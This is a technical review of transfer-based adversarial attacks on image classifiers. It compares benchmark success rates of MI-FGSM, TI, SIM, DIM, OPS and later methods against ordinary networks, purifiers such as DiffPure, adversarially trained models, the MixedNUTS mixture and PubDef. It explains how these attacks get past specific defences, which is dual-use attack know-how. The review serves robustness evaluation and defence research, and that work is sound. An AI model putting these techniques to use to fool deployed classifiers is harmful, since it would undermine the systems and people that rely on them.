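Well over a hundred transfer attacks now exist, and most of the papers introducing them used their own networks, images and settings. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred of them under common settings for their 2026 benchmark. They computed most of the untargeted examples on ResNet-50, from 1,000 images shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, with a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6.

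They then tried the examples on eight ordinary models and five defences. The ordinary models were four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and four vision transformers. The defences were an adversarially trained network, the denoiser HGD, randomised smoothing, and two purifiers, NRP and DiffPure. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations. DiffPure adds noise to the picture, then rebuilds it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

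The table compares the four methods with OPS, the most successful attack in the benchmark. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built OPS from many random alterations of the image. TI, SIM and DIM each include momentum. The first two rows are averages over the models named, and only the last row includes the adversarially trained network.

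| Target | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | TI | SIM | DIM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 | 49.6% | 54.9% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 98.7% |
| ViT, PiT, Visformer, Swin | 22.8% | 24.7% | 18.5% | 38.3% | 40.5% | 94.8% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 18.2% | 25.4% | 35.6% | 42.0% | 98.1% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 27.6% | 32.5% | 28.3% | 28.8% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 57.7% | 56.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 92.5% |
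| DiffPure | 13.3% | 12.7% | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 88.9% |
| All thirteen models | 38.3% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 91.2% |

The averages in the last row include the surrogate, which each of the six attacks fooled at least 97.8% of the time. Without it, the average falls to 33.1% for MI-FGSM, 45.6% for DIM and 90.4% for OPS.

The benchmark tested each addition separately, so it has no result for SI-NI-TI-DIM, the combination that a tester would normally run. The gap between DIM and OPS therefore overstates how much weaker the older methods are.

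### Choosing an attack for the target

TI and plain MI-FGSM have almost the same overall average, but TI does worse against most transformers and much better against DiffPure. Anyone who picked an attack by its overall average would drop TI, even though it is the best of the four methods against DiffPure and randomised smoothing.

The patch-wise attack in the same benchmark shows a similar pattern, fooling Swin on only 20.6% of images but DiffPure on 38.3%. When its steps push a pixel value past the budget, it spreads the excess over the neighbouring pixels, which also makes the perturbation coarser. Since the patch-wise attack is not based on shifting the image, this result supports the view that TI works by making perturbations coarse.

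DIM beat TI on HGD by 16.6 points here, but TI was well ahead in the 2019 tests by Dong, Pang and colleagues, which used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The two methods' ranking on the same defence can change when the surrogate and image size change, so a tester should run both, separately and combined.

The purifiers also show that a low attack success rate can be weak evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that a defence that transforms an image before classifying it can appear robust merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the original classifier. DiffPure fits this description. Tested only with MI-FGSM, it would seem to stop nearly seven attacks in eight, yet OPS fooled it on 88.9% of images with the same surrogate and budget.

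Attacks from convolutional surrogates can fool undefended transformers too. OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of images. MI-FGSM fooled it on only 14.5%, so a test using MI-FGSM alone could make ViT look resistant. A tester can also compute the attack on a transformer. LL2S, which randomises parts of a ViT surrogate such as its attention heads, fooled Swin on 92.7% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%, and averaged 75.6% over the thirteen models.

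### What the successors changed

A single formula covers most of the successors. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* writes it, apart from small changes of notation, as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[J(T(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

where δ is the perturbation and T is an alteration drawn at random, such as the resizing and padding in DIM. Newer attacks mostly draw T from a wider range, or average over more draws at each step.

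Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) uses random noise. It measures how the average gradient in a neighbourhood of the image differs from the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\nabla J(x')] - \nabla J(x)$$

VMI-FGSM adds V to the current gradient before updating the momentum. If V comes from the current image, as in Wang and colleagues' printed formula, the two copies of ∇J(x) cancel and the attack follows the average gradient of the neighbours. The original algorithm takes V from the previous step, so the cancellation is only approximate. VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. On the four transformers, it averaged 46.7%, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM.

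Admix, which extends SIM by mixing in other pictures, averaged 56.6%, 8.7 points more than SIM. Part of this gain may come from extra averaging, because Admix computes gradients for several mixed pictures at every scale.

Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them at random, then averages the gradient over several such versions. This is meant to make the surrogate's heat maps more consistent with those of other models. The original motivation for TI was similar, but BSR moves image regions much further than a 7-pixel shift does. BSR averaged 74.0% and fooled both Swin and HGD on 84.7% of images, far more than TI did. But the two were level on DiffPure, at 32.4% and 32.3%, even though TI uses only one gradient per step.

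Other attacks also alter different parts of the image separately. SIA, which applies a different transformation to each block, averaged 71.1%, and DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically, averaged 74.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that local changes work better than global ones.

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced L2T, an attack that chooses the transformation at each step instead of fixing it in advance. L2T averaged 76.4%, second to OPS among the attacks that transform the input.

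### Why OPS gains so much, and what it costs

OPS combines most of these ideas. At each step, the attacker makes several copies of the current image and adds different random noise to each. The attacker then applies several randomly chosen operators to each noisy copy and computes a gradient for every result, plus one for the unaltered image. The attack averages all these gradients and continues exactly like MI-FGSM.

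Each operator is a chain of one to four basic alterations, such as SIM's scaling, DIM's resizing and padding, or common data augmentations. The noise can be up to three times the budget, or 48 grey levels at a budget of 16. This doesn't break the test's rules, because the noise is only in the copies used to compute gradients, not in the submitted image.

With T steps, N_e noise patterns and N_p operators per pattern, the attack needs

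$$T \cdot (N_e \cdot N_p + 1)$$

gradients per image. Guo and colleagues tested three main settings with ten steps and ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The first row gives the best result on each target from eight other recent attacks, including VMI-FGSM, BSR and L2T.

| Attack | Gradients per image | ViT | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight others | varies | 56.1% | 87.6% | 36.0% | 64.2% |
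| OPS, 5 × 5 draws | 260 | 58.7% | 90.6% | 42.7% | 69.7% |
| OPS, 10 × 10 draws | 1,010 | 71.2% | 95.9% | 50.9% | 81.9% |
| OPS, 30 × 30 draws | 9,010 | 76.3% | 97.8% | 57.8% | 86.4% |

At the default of 5 × 5 draws, OPS beat the best competing method by only 2.6 to 6.7 points on these targets, and it did slightly worse than two competing methods on the undefended DenseNet-121. Much of its advantage comes from the number of draws. On ViT, the success rate levelled off at around 20 × 20 draws, or 4,010 gradients.

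Guo and colleagues also plotted success on ViT against running time. With little computing time, DIM and its five-size version, DEM, succeeded more often than OPS. Guo and colleagues explain that most of their operators are less effective than DIM's resizing, and that a small number of draws may not include resizing at all. OPS keeps improving with more draws, so it eventually overtakes both methods.

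The noise in OPS may explain its results on DiffPure and randomised smoothing. Both defences also add noise to the image, and OPS searches for a perturbation that still works under strong noise. Guo and colleagues didn't test OPS without noise on these defences, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

Running times are manageable. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for MI-FGSM on four ResNets, 1,000 images would take roughly 12 minutes with 260 gradients per image, 45 minutes with 1,010, and nearly seven hours with 9,010. Wang and colleagues give the details of their settings only in their published code, so readers can't match their 91.2% to one of these gradient counts from the paper alone.

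### Newer methods that lose to older ones

Several newer attacks did worse than older ones in the benchmark. DEM, which dates from 2020, scored 68.1%. Of the fifteen later attacks that transform the input, seven scored lower than DEM, one tied and seven scored higher. ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, at 39.7% to 41.8%, also scored lower than DIM.

Gradient-based attacks show the same pattern. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after VMI-FGSM (2021) have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smoother one and adapts the step size, averaged 36.3%, less than MI-FGSM.

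Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out relevant baselines. That explanation is reasonable, but their own comparison equalises the perturbation budget, step size and number of steps, but not the number of gradients computed. VMI-FGSM samples many neighbours at each step, while IE-FGSM (43.1%) averages two gradients, so IE-FGSM isn't necessarily the worse choice for a given amount of computing time, despite its lower score. Other low scores are not evidence about whether newer methods beat older ones. The staircase method I-FGS²M, for example, scored only 31.4%, but it modifies I-FGSM, which scored 27.7%, and would probably do better with momentum.

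A recent attack is therefore not necessarily a strong test of a defence. DEM or VMI-FGSM would often be harder to withstand.

### Does better optimisation help?

Lin and colleagues treated poor transfer as overfitting, but one of their proposed remedies was a better optimiser. Wang and colleagues similarly associate faster convergence with better transfer. Better optimisation is in tension with the overfitting explanation, since an attack that maximises the surrogate's loss more effectively could also overfit more.

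In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that I-FGSM's success rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty. They blame the fixed step size. A sign step moves every pixel value by α however small its gradient is, so the step's length relative to the gradient, α/|gᵢ|, grows as the gradient shrinks. An attack near a maximum therefore keeps jumping about.

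Their remedy, MDCS, multiplies each entry of the momentum by a factor that can only stay the same or fall during the attack. Added to MI-FGSM, it raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, but lowered it on HGD from 17.4% to 16.2%. (As printed, the method has the same scaling problem as NI-FGSM, because the factor never exceeds 1, so the image would hardly change. A working program presumably divides by the mean.)

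Tao and colleagues prove that MDCS converges at the best possible rate when the loss is concave within the budget. However, the proof concerns the surrogate's loss, so it can't explain why the examples fool a different network.

In their tests, however, AutoAttack transferred poorly. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks used mainly in white-box tests, where it is very strong. It fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.5% of images, but its examples fooled Inception-v3 on only 13.9%, compared with 18.5% for I-FGSM and 36.3% for MI-FGSM. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops modifying an image once it fools the surrogate, which may leave the image only just across the class boundary.

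### Flat maxima

A popular explanation is that perturbations transfer better if they lie on a flat maximum, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. If another network's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, a point on a broad plateau will still have a high loss, while a point on a narrow peak may not. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues call this a prevailing belief among attack and defence researchers and examine whether theory supports it.

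Several attacks look for flat maxima directly. RAP first finds the small extra change that lowers the loss most, then computes its gradient there, so it climbs towards points where even the worst nearby loss is high. Other attacks penalise the size of the gradient, which is small on a plateau. Maximising J(x) − λ‖∇J(x)‖ seems to require the Hessian H, the huge matrix of second derivatives, but only its product with the unit vector u along the gradient matters. Two gradients are enough to approximate this product:

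$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla J(x + r u) - \nabla J(x)}{r}$$

Here r is a small distance. The GNP and PGN attacks both use this kind of approximation. The MEF attack samples neighbours of the image and tries to raise the loss where it is lowest.

The benchmark results are mixed on whether targeting flatness improves transfer. MEF and PGN had the two highest averages among gradient-based attacks, at 77.5% and 70.6%, but RAP and GNP, which also target flatness, reached 53.6% and 43.6%. Unlike RAP and GNP, MEF and PGN also average gradients over many sampled neighbours. GRA, Zhu's attack with the "decay indicator", does this too, and its average score was 67.9%, 2.7 points below PGN's, even though it has no explicit term for flatness. Gradient averaging may therefore account for most of the gain.

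Averaging and flatness are hard to separate, though, because averaging favours flat maxima anyway. For small independent noise n with variance σ² at each pixel value,

$$\mathbb{E}[J(x+n)] \approx J(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i^2}$$

At a sharp maximum the second derivatives are strongly negative, so the average loss over nearby points is well below the loss at the peak. Maximising the average therefore favours a flatter maximum of the same height. OPS may benefit from this even though it was not designed to find flat maxima. To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to compare attacks that use the same neighbours and number of gradients but differ in flatness.

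### Gradient similarity

Another explanation is that an attack transfers when the surrogate's gradient resembles the target's. For one small sign step this follows directly from the linear approximation of the loss. Let s be the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies in entries where the two networks' signs agree. The target's loss then rises by about

$$(2s - 1)\cdot \epsilon \cdot \|\nabla J_{\text{target}}\|_1$$

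If s is 50%, the step has no effect. At 55%, it has a tenth of the effect of a white-box step of the same size, which can be enough because the white-box effect is so large.

Attacks generated on ResNet-50 transferred much better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* likewise describes transfer as highly dependent on how similar the source and target models are.

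Changing the surrogate gives better evidence. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training pictures, which other networks also learn from. It averaged 86.4%, more than any other attack in the benchmark except OPS, and fooled DiffPure on 75.3% of images. On randomised smoothing it beat OPS, by 85.7% to 69.4%. Wang and colleagues normally combined altered surrogates with MI-FGSM, so the difference from MI-FGSM's 38.3% should come almost entirely from the fine-tuning. This combination also needs few gradients per image once the surrogate is ready. Fine-tuning may change other properties, such as how smooth the gradients are, so the result doesn't prove that similarity is the cause.

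Making the surrogates' gradients agree has had less consistent results. CWA encourages this agreement and also looks for flat maxima. With four convolutional surrogates, its average success rate was about seven points lower than that of plain averaging. It fooled one of its own surrogates, ResNet-50, on only 87.1% of images, so ten steps may have been too few. Reducing conflict between gradients helped in the larger, mostly targeted tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, so agreement may matter more when there are many surrogates or when the attack aims for a particular label.

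Gradient similarity is also a limited guide. A tester can't measure it without the target's gradients. The gradients of both networks also change over ten steps, so a tester may learn little about the finished example from similarity at the clean image.

### Interaction between perturbed pixels

Changes to different pixels can also reinforce each other. Suppose changing one patch of pixels raises the loss by 1, changing another also raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 5. The interaction is then 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. A perturbation that depends on such interactions should transfer less well than one whose parts work separately, since another network may not combine the two patches in the same way.

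The interaction-reduced attack (IR) adds a penalty for interaction to the loss. Its developers found that negative interactions, where two changes together do less than the sum of their separate effects, go with better transfer. But in the benchmark the penalty made hardly any difference, with IR's average within 1.5 points of plain MI-FGSM's. Interaction may be correlated with transfer without affecting it. For example, averaging over altered copies could both improve transfer and reduce interaction. One set of ten-step runs isn't enough to tell, but it gives testers no reason to add the penalty.

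*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* gives an explanation closer to the idea of overfitting, arguing that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate's local gradients. This explanation and the link that Liu and Wang found between transfer and tolerance to shifts are both compatible with the success of attacks that vary the input. Nearly every other explanation is too, so the benchmark alone can't distinguish between them.

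### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, take far more steps than attacks that aim for any mistake. Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones, with the same perturbation budget and step size. Each attack in this table used ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
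| BSR | 27.2% | 4.4% | 29.2% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% | 2.9% |

The Everywhere attack computes its gradient on many small regions of the image joined together, so that the chosen label's features appear all over the picture. Wang and colleagues describe it as the best targeted attack that transforms the input, but L2T beat it on every target in this table, averaging 56.6% against 41.3%. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, so its lead suggests that choosing good transformations matters more than using a method built for targeted attacks.

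Using momentum and several surrogates isn't enough to make targeted attacks transfer reliably to the four transformers. A plain ensemble attack reached the chosen label less than 1% of the time on each one.

The Logit attack changes the loss. The usual loss has hardly any gradient left once the surrogate is confident of the chosen label, which can happen long before the 300th step, so Logit raises the label's raw score instead. It averaged only 14.8% and reached the chosen label on 57.2% of images even on its own surrogate. CFM, which mixes the surrogate's internal features with those of other, clean images, averaged 37.7%.

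Most defences stopped targeted transfer almost completely. The exception was HGD, where L2T reached the chosen label more often than on the undefended VGG-16. The OPS rates of 36.3% on randomised smoothing and 39.1% on DiffPure probably count any wrong label as a success, because OPS reached only 19.7% on VGG-16 and no other targeted attack that transforms the input got above 2.9% on DiffPure.

A defence that stops targeted transfer attacks may still be weak against untargeted ones. L2T fooled DiffPure on 42.1% of images in its untargeted version but only 2.9% in its targeted version, so targeted results alone show only how a defence performs on the easier task.

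### Vision-language models

Vision-language models process images and text together, for example to find the caption that matches a picture. The ideas behind the four methods have carried over to attacks on these models, but there is little direct evidence about the methods themselves. Wang and colleagues list attacks on visual question answering that combine momentum with data augmentation, and the frequency-filtering attack on closed multimodal models works similarly to TI.

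Tao and colleagues tested attacks on four image-and-text retrieval models, with a budget of 8. Plain PGD usually transferred poorly. Attacks that altered both the image and the text, and used many augmented pairs, transferred much better. The best existing attack still varied widely, succeeding on about a quarter of cases for some pairs of models and more than 95% for others. It transferred best between models with similar designs, as attacks on image classifiers do.

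These specialised attacks still use the basic loop of sign steps and clipping. When Tao and colleagues replaced the fixed steps with decaying ones, transfer improved for every pair of models they reported, by up to about eight points, so the optimiser matters for these attacks too. They didn't test momentum, resizing, smoothing and scaling separately, so their results don't show how much each would contribute.

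Other work looks for a single perturbation that works on many images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) provides a collection of such perturbations for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and reports that they transfer across datasets, architectures and tasks. A tester can use them without computing any gradients, but their success rates aren't comparable with those of the four methods, which compute a separate perturbation for each image.

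## What these attacks reveal about adversarially trained models

SI-NI-TI-DIM fooled the ensemble adversarially trained networks on more than 90% of images, but those networks had been trained on examples from single-step attacks. Adversarial training now usually uses iterative attacks, which makes networks far harder to fool by transfer. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy tested this most thoroughly in *RobustBlack* (2024, revised February 2026).

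### Ordinary surrogates at a budget of 4

Djilani and colleagues tested nine robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They ran ten transfer attacks and four attacks that query the target, using 5,000 validation images. The perturbation budget was 4/255, which is standard on RobustBench but a quarter of what most transfer papers use. Most of the transfer attacks used a WideResNet-50-2 with ordinary training as the surrogate and took ten steps of 2 grey levels.

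These are the success rates on five of the robust networks. Square, one of the query attacks, changes randomly placed squares of the image and uses the target's scores to keep only the changes that help the attack. It could make up to 1,000 queries per image.

| Robust target | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.28% | 1.41% | 2.26% | 20.58% | 50.53% |
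| ResNet-50 | 1.68% | 2.20% | 2.81% | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.34% | 1.99% | 2.78% | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.49% | 0.74% | 1.07% | 8.56% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 0.56% | 0.85% | 1.14% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

(The AutoAttack column appears to count only images that the network first classified correctly. The accuracy of ResNet-50 under AutoAttack is 34.96%, so its error rate over all images is about 65%.)

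On an undefended ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded on 57.8% of images, DIM on 71.3% and TI on 43.6%. The attacks therefore worked, but almost none of their success carried over to the robust networks. AutoAttack, which had full access to the model, fooled the robust ResNet-50 about 16 times as often as TI did.

TI was the weakest of the three methods on the undefended network and the strongest on all five robust ones. All three methods use momentum, and Djilani and colleagues' TI also resizes the image at random, like DIM, so the difference between DIM and TI comes mainly from the blur. The blur helps against adversarially trained targets, as in the 2019 tests, but it adds less than one percentage point in Djilani and colleagues' tests.

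Rates this low are of little use for ranking defences. ResNet-18 looks slightly more robust than ResNet-50 under all three transfer attacks, although AutoAttack fools ResNet-18 more often. The 0.4-point gap under MI-FGSM amounts to at most 20 images.

The study did not test SIM or SI-NI-TI-DIM. The closest attack it tested was Admix, which also averages over five scaled copies and fooled ResNet-50 on 2.68% of images and Swin-L on 0.87%. Adding more ordinary surrogates doesn't seem to be enough either. BASES attacks ten together and uses queries to adjust their weights, but it fooled ResNet-50 on only 2.83% of images and Swin-L on 1.26%.

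### Larger budgets and more steps

Djilani and colleagues repeated the tests at budgets of 8 and 16, still with the ordinary surrogate:

| Target | Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | TI | 43.6% | 66.4% | 83.5% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 1.7% | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | TI | 2.8% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
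| Robust Swin-L | MI-FGSM | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Robust Swin-L | TI | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.8% |

The last column allows a rough comparison with the older defences. TI fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 18.0% of images. A similar attack by Dong, Pang and colleagues, which also used one ordinary surrogate, fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 46.9%. The networks and image sizes differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

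Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 made little difference to MI-FGSM, raising its success rate from 11.2% to 13.3% on the robust ResNet-50 and from 3.4% to 3.6% on Swin-L. These runs used a budget of 16, which is easy to miss in the main text, so they don't show what extra steps would do at a budget of 4. The paper is also unclear about its highest figure for Square, 79%. One passage presents it as a result at a budget of 16, while another says it is the success rate on the undefended network at a budget of 4.

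### Why ordinary surrogates fail

An attack crafted on an ordinary network exploits weaknesses that Djilani and colleagues call blind spots, and adversarial training has largely removed these from the target. To test this idea, they compared the directions of surrogate and target loss gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust networks differed greatly in architecture and size.

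Sharing an architecture doesn't make up for this. The ordinary surrogate and one of the robust targets are both WideResNet-50-2, yet MI-FGSM fooled that target on only 1.34% of images.

The earlier formula for gradient similarity suggests a second reason. A transferred step has (2s − 1) times the effect of a white-box step, where s is the share of the target's gradient on which the two networks' gradient signs agree. Adversarial training tends to reduce both s and the white-box effect. Suppose a white-box step raises the loss by 20 on an ordinary target, where s is 55%, and by 2 on a robust target, where s is 52%. The transferred step then raises the loss by 2 on the ordinary target and by 0.08 on the robust one.

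None of this suggests gradient masking, because AutoAttack is far ahead of the transfer attacks on every network.

### A mixed network that ranked second

The transfer attacks did expose something about one defence. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined two finished networks to get the accuracy of one and the robustness of the other, without any further training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
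|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-L, ordinary | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| Swin-L, robust | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Mixture of the two | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The method relies on robust networks being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. It first reshapes the robust network's scores so that small leads shrink and large leads grow. It then gives each label i the score

$$s_i = (1-\alpha)\cdot o_i + \alpha \cdot p_i$$

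where pᵢ is the robust network's reshaped probability and oᵢ is 1 for the label that the ordinary network chose and 0 for all others. On ImageNet α is 0.997. If the two networks disagree, the robust one prevails only if its label leads the other by more than (1 − α)/α, or about 0.003.

Suppose the robust network gives "dog" 0.400 and "cat" 0.398, and the ordinary network predicts "cat". The combined scores are 0.3988 for "dog" and 0.3998 for "cat", so the ordinary network's prediction changes the answer to "cat". If the robust network had given "cat" only 0.390, the answer would have stayed "dog". An attacker can therefore change the answer when the robust network's top two scores are close by fooling only the ordinary network, which is much easier to do by transfer.

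The results of Djilani and colleagues fit this explanation. At a budget of 4, MI-FGSM fooled the mixture on 2.03% of images and DIM on 2.65%, the highest rates among the nine robust networks. For the robust Swin-L by itself, the rates were 0.56% and 0.85%. TI, which is weaker against ordinary networks, fooled the mixture on 1.76% of images, a lower rate than for the three older ResNets.

Djilani and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that these trends persist at larger budgets. At a budget of 16, MI-FGSM fooled the mixture on 6.2% of images, fewer than the 10.0% to 12.4% for the ResNets but more than the 3.4% to 4.4% for the other large networks.

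The AutoAttack result still seems sound. The mixture uses only the ordinary network's chosen label, which blocks that network's gradient, so Bai and colleagues attacked a differentiable stand-in for the mixture and transferred the examples to the real one. A second method kept the mixture's real outputs but used the stand-in's gradients, and gave nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 58.62% compared with 58.50%. On the smaller dataset CIFAR-100, Square found no images that the gradient attacks had missed, but it found twelve when the researchers made the stand-in less helpful to the attacker.

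The transfer tests did not break the mixture, and their 2% success rate is far below AutoAttack's. But they showed that an attacker with only an ordinary public network succeeds about three times as often on the mixture as on its robust half. The mixture's leaderboard rank doesn't reflect this difference, or a smaller one under AutoAttack. By Bai and colleagues' figures, AutoAttack overturned 28% of the mixture's correct answers and 25% of Swin-L's, because the mixture starts from a higher clean accuracy.

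### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also download robust networks from RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one as surrogates, at a budget of 4. Each cell shows the figure for the ordinary surrogate first, then the robust one.

| Target | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 16.0% | 66.0% → 15.3% | 41.5% → 8.5% |
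| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.0% → 12.4% | 1.5% → 13.8% | 2.0% → 12.4% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% → 9.7% | 0.9% → 9.7% | 1.2% → 7.3% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5% → 8.9% | 0.9% → 8.7% | 1.2% → 6.8% |
| Mixture | 2.0% → 7.6% | 2.8% → 7.1% | 2.1% → 5.1% |

Averaged over all the attacks, using the robust surrogate lowered the success rate by about 35 percentage points against the undefended target and raised it by about 6.4 points against the robust ones. With the robust surrogate, the mixture was harder to fool than Swin-L, the reverse of the earlier result. The mixture's apparent weakness therefore depends on the attacker choosing an ordinary surrogate.

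The robust surrogate's 8.9% success rate on Swin-L is low, but even AutoAttack, with white-box access, fools the model on only 26.0% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. With AutoAttack as the white-box attack, this ratio for MI-FGSM on Swin-L rises from 2% with the ordinary surrogate to 34% with the robust one. Djilani and colleagues stress how little even the best attack achieves against strong defences, but their robust surrogate did fairly well relative to what AutoAttack achieves at this budget.

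The robust surrogate also changed which method was best. TI did worse than DIM on all five targets and never clearly beat MI-FGSM. DIM did about as well as MI-FGSM on the two large robust networks. This agrees with Jiang and Chen's finding that random resizing helps little or even hurts when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Their explanation, that such a surrogate's gradient has little noise to remove, may also apply to TI, which blurs the gradient.

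One attack, LGV, is an accidental control. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it. When LGV did this to the robust network, all ten versions that the researchers checked had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. LGV then fooled Swin-L on only 1.6% of images but the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.3%. Since LGV used the same architecture and starting weights as the other attacks, their advantage against robust targets seems to come from the surrogate's robustness.

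### How far "Defense That Attacks" disagrees

In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa found that attacks transfer better to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets when the surrogate is adversarially trained. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer test used 2,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16, four small surrogates and eight larger targets, with each model in both versions. The attack was MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image at evenly spaced brightness levels, much as SIM averages over darkened copies.

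Awad and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after the attack. Robust targets have lower clean accuracy than the other targets, averaging 64.3% compared with 78.3%, so the table also gives the share of clean accuracy that each attack removed.

| Surrogates | Targets | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 26.6% | 66% |
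| Ordinary | Robust | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 13.2% | 80% |

Both studies found that a robust surrogate works much better against robust targets. Their results conflict only on ordinary targets, where Djilani and colleagues measured a large loss from using a robust surrogate and Awad and colleagues measured a moderate gain.

The budget probably explains most of the conflict. Bai and colleagues list the robust surrogate from *RobustBlack* at 73.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.9% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4. Even a very strong attack therefore overturns only about a third of its correct answers, and an attack that can't fool its own surrogate is unlikely to fool other models. Awad and colleagues trained their networks at a budget of only 2. Their four robust surrogates had 4% to 8% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 5, so at 16 the attack should fool them almost every time.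 Attacks from Jiang and Chen's robust ResNet-50 also transferred better than attacks from their ordinary one at this budget.

Architecture may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Djilani and colleagues' only undefended target was a ResNet-50, a close relative of their surrogate. In Awad and colleagues' data, the ordinary surrogate also produces more effective examples than the robust one when the ordinary target belongs to the same family. Examples from the ordinary DenseNet-121 left DenseNet-201 with 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for examples from the robust version. EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-Tiny show the same pattern against larger members of their families. Testing the *RobustBlack* surrogates at a budget of 16 against a wider set of ordinary targets would show whether any real disagreement remains.

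Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the image features the networks use. Their heat maps show a robust DenseNet-121 relying on an ostrich's head, body and legs, and an ordinary one relying on feather texture and background. Perturbations to features that many networks share should transfer more widely. This explanation is plausible, but a few heat maps aren't enough to establish it.

In the third row of the table, the robust targets kept 48.1% accuracy at a budget of 16 when the attacks used ordinary surrogates. Under PGD, the same targets kept only 6% to 13% accuracy at a smaller budget of 5. Testing with ordinary surrogates alone would therefore have made very weak defences look respectable.

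Awad and colleagues conclude that wider use of adversarial training could make defended networks easier to attack, because it gives attackers good surrogates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about purifiers. They ran PGD through one diffusion purifier and transferred the images to other purifiers in front of the same classifier. At a budget of only 4, the images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. If defences of one type share weaknesses to this extent, keeping the exact purifier secret or switching between purifiers at random gives little protection.

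### PubDef: training against public surrogates

A defender who expects transfer attacks from public networks can also train against them directly. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can use any public model but can't train one or send many queries. The defender keeps the network's weights secret and relies on measures such as query limits to stop other attacks.

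PubDef resembles ensemble adversarial training, but it selects its fixed networks by how they were trained. It sorts public models into four groups: those trained normally, those trained adversarially under a pixel budget, those trained adversarially under an L2 budget, and those trained to resist corruptions such as blur. It computes PGD examples in advance on one model from each group, then trains the defended network on a mixture of these examples and clean images. The ImageNet version uses three source models because public models trained adversarially under an L2 budget were hard to find.

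Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the result with eleven methods from each of 24 public models, 264 attacks in all, and reported the accuracy under the most successful one. These are the ImageNet results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

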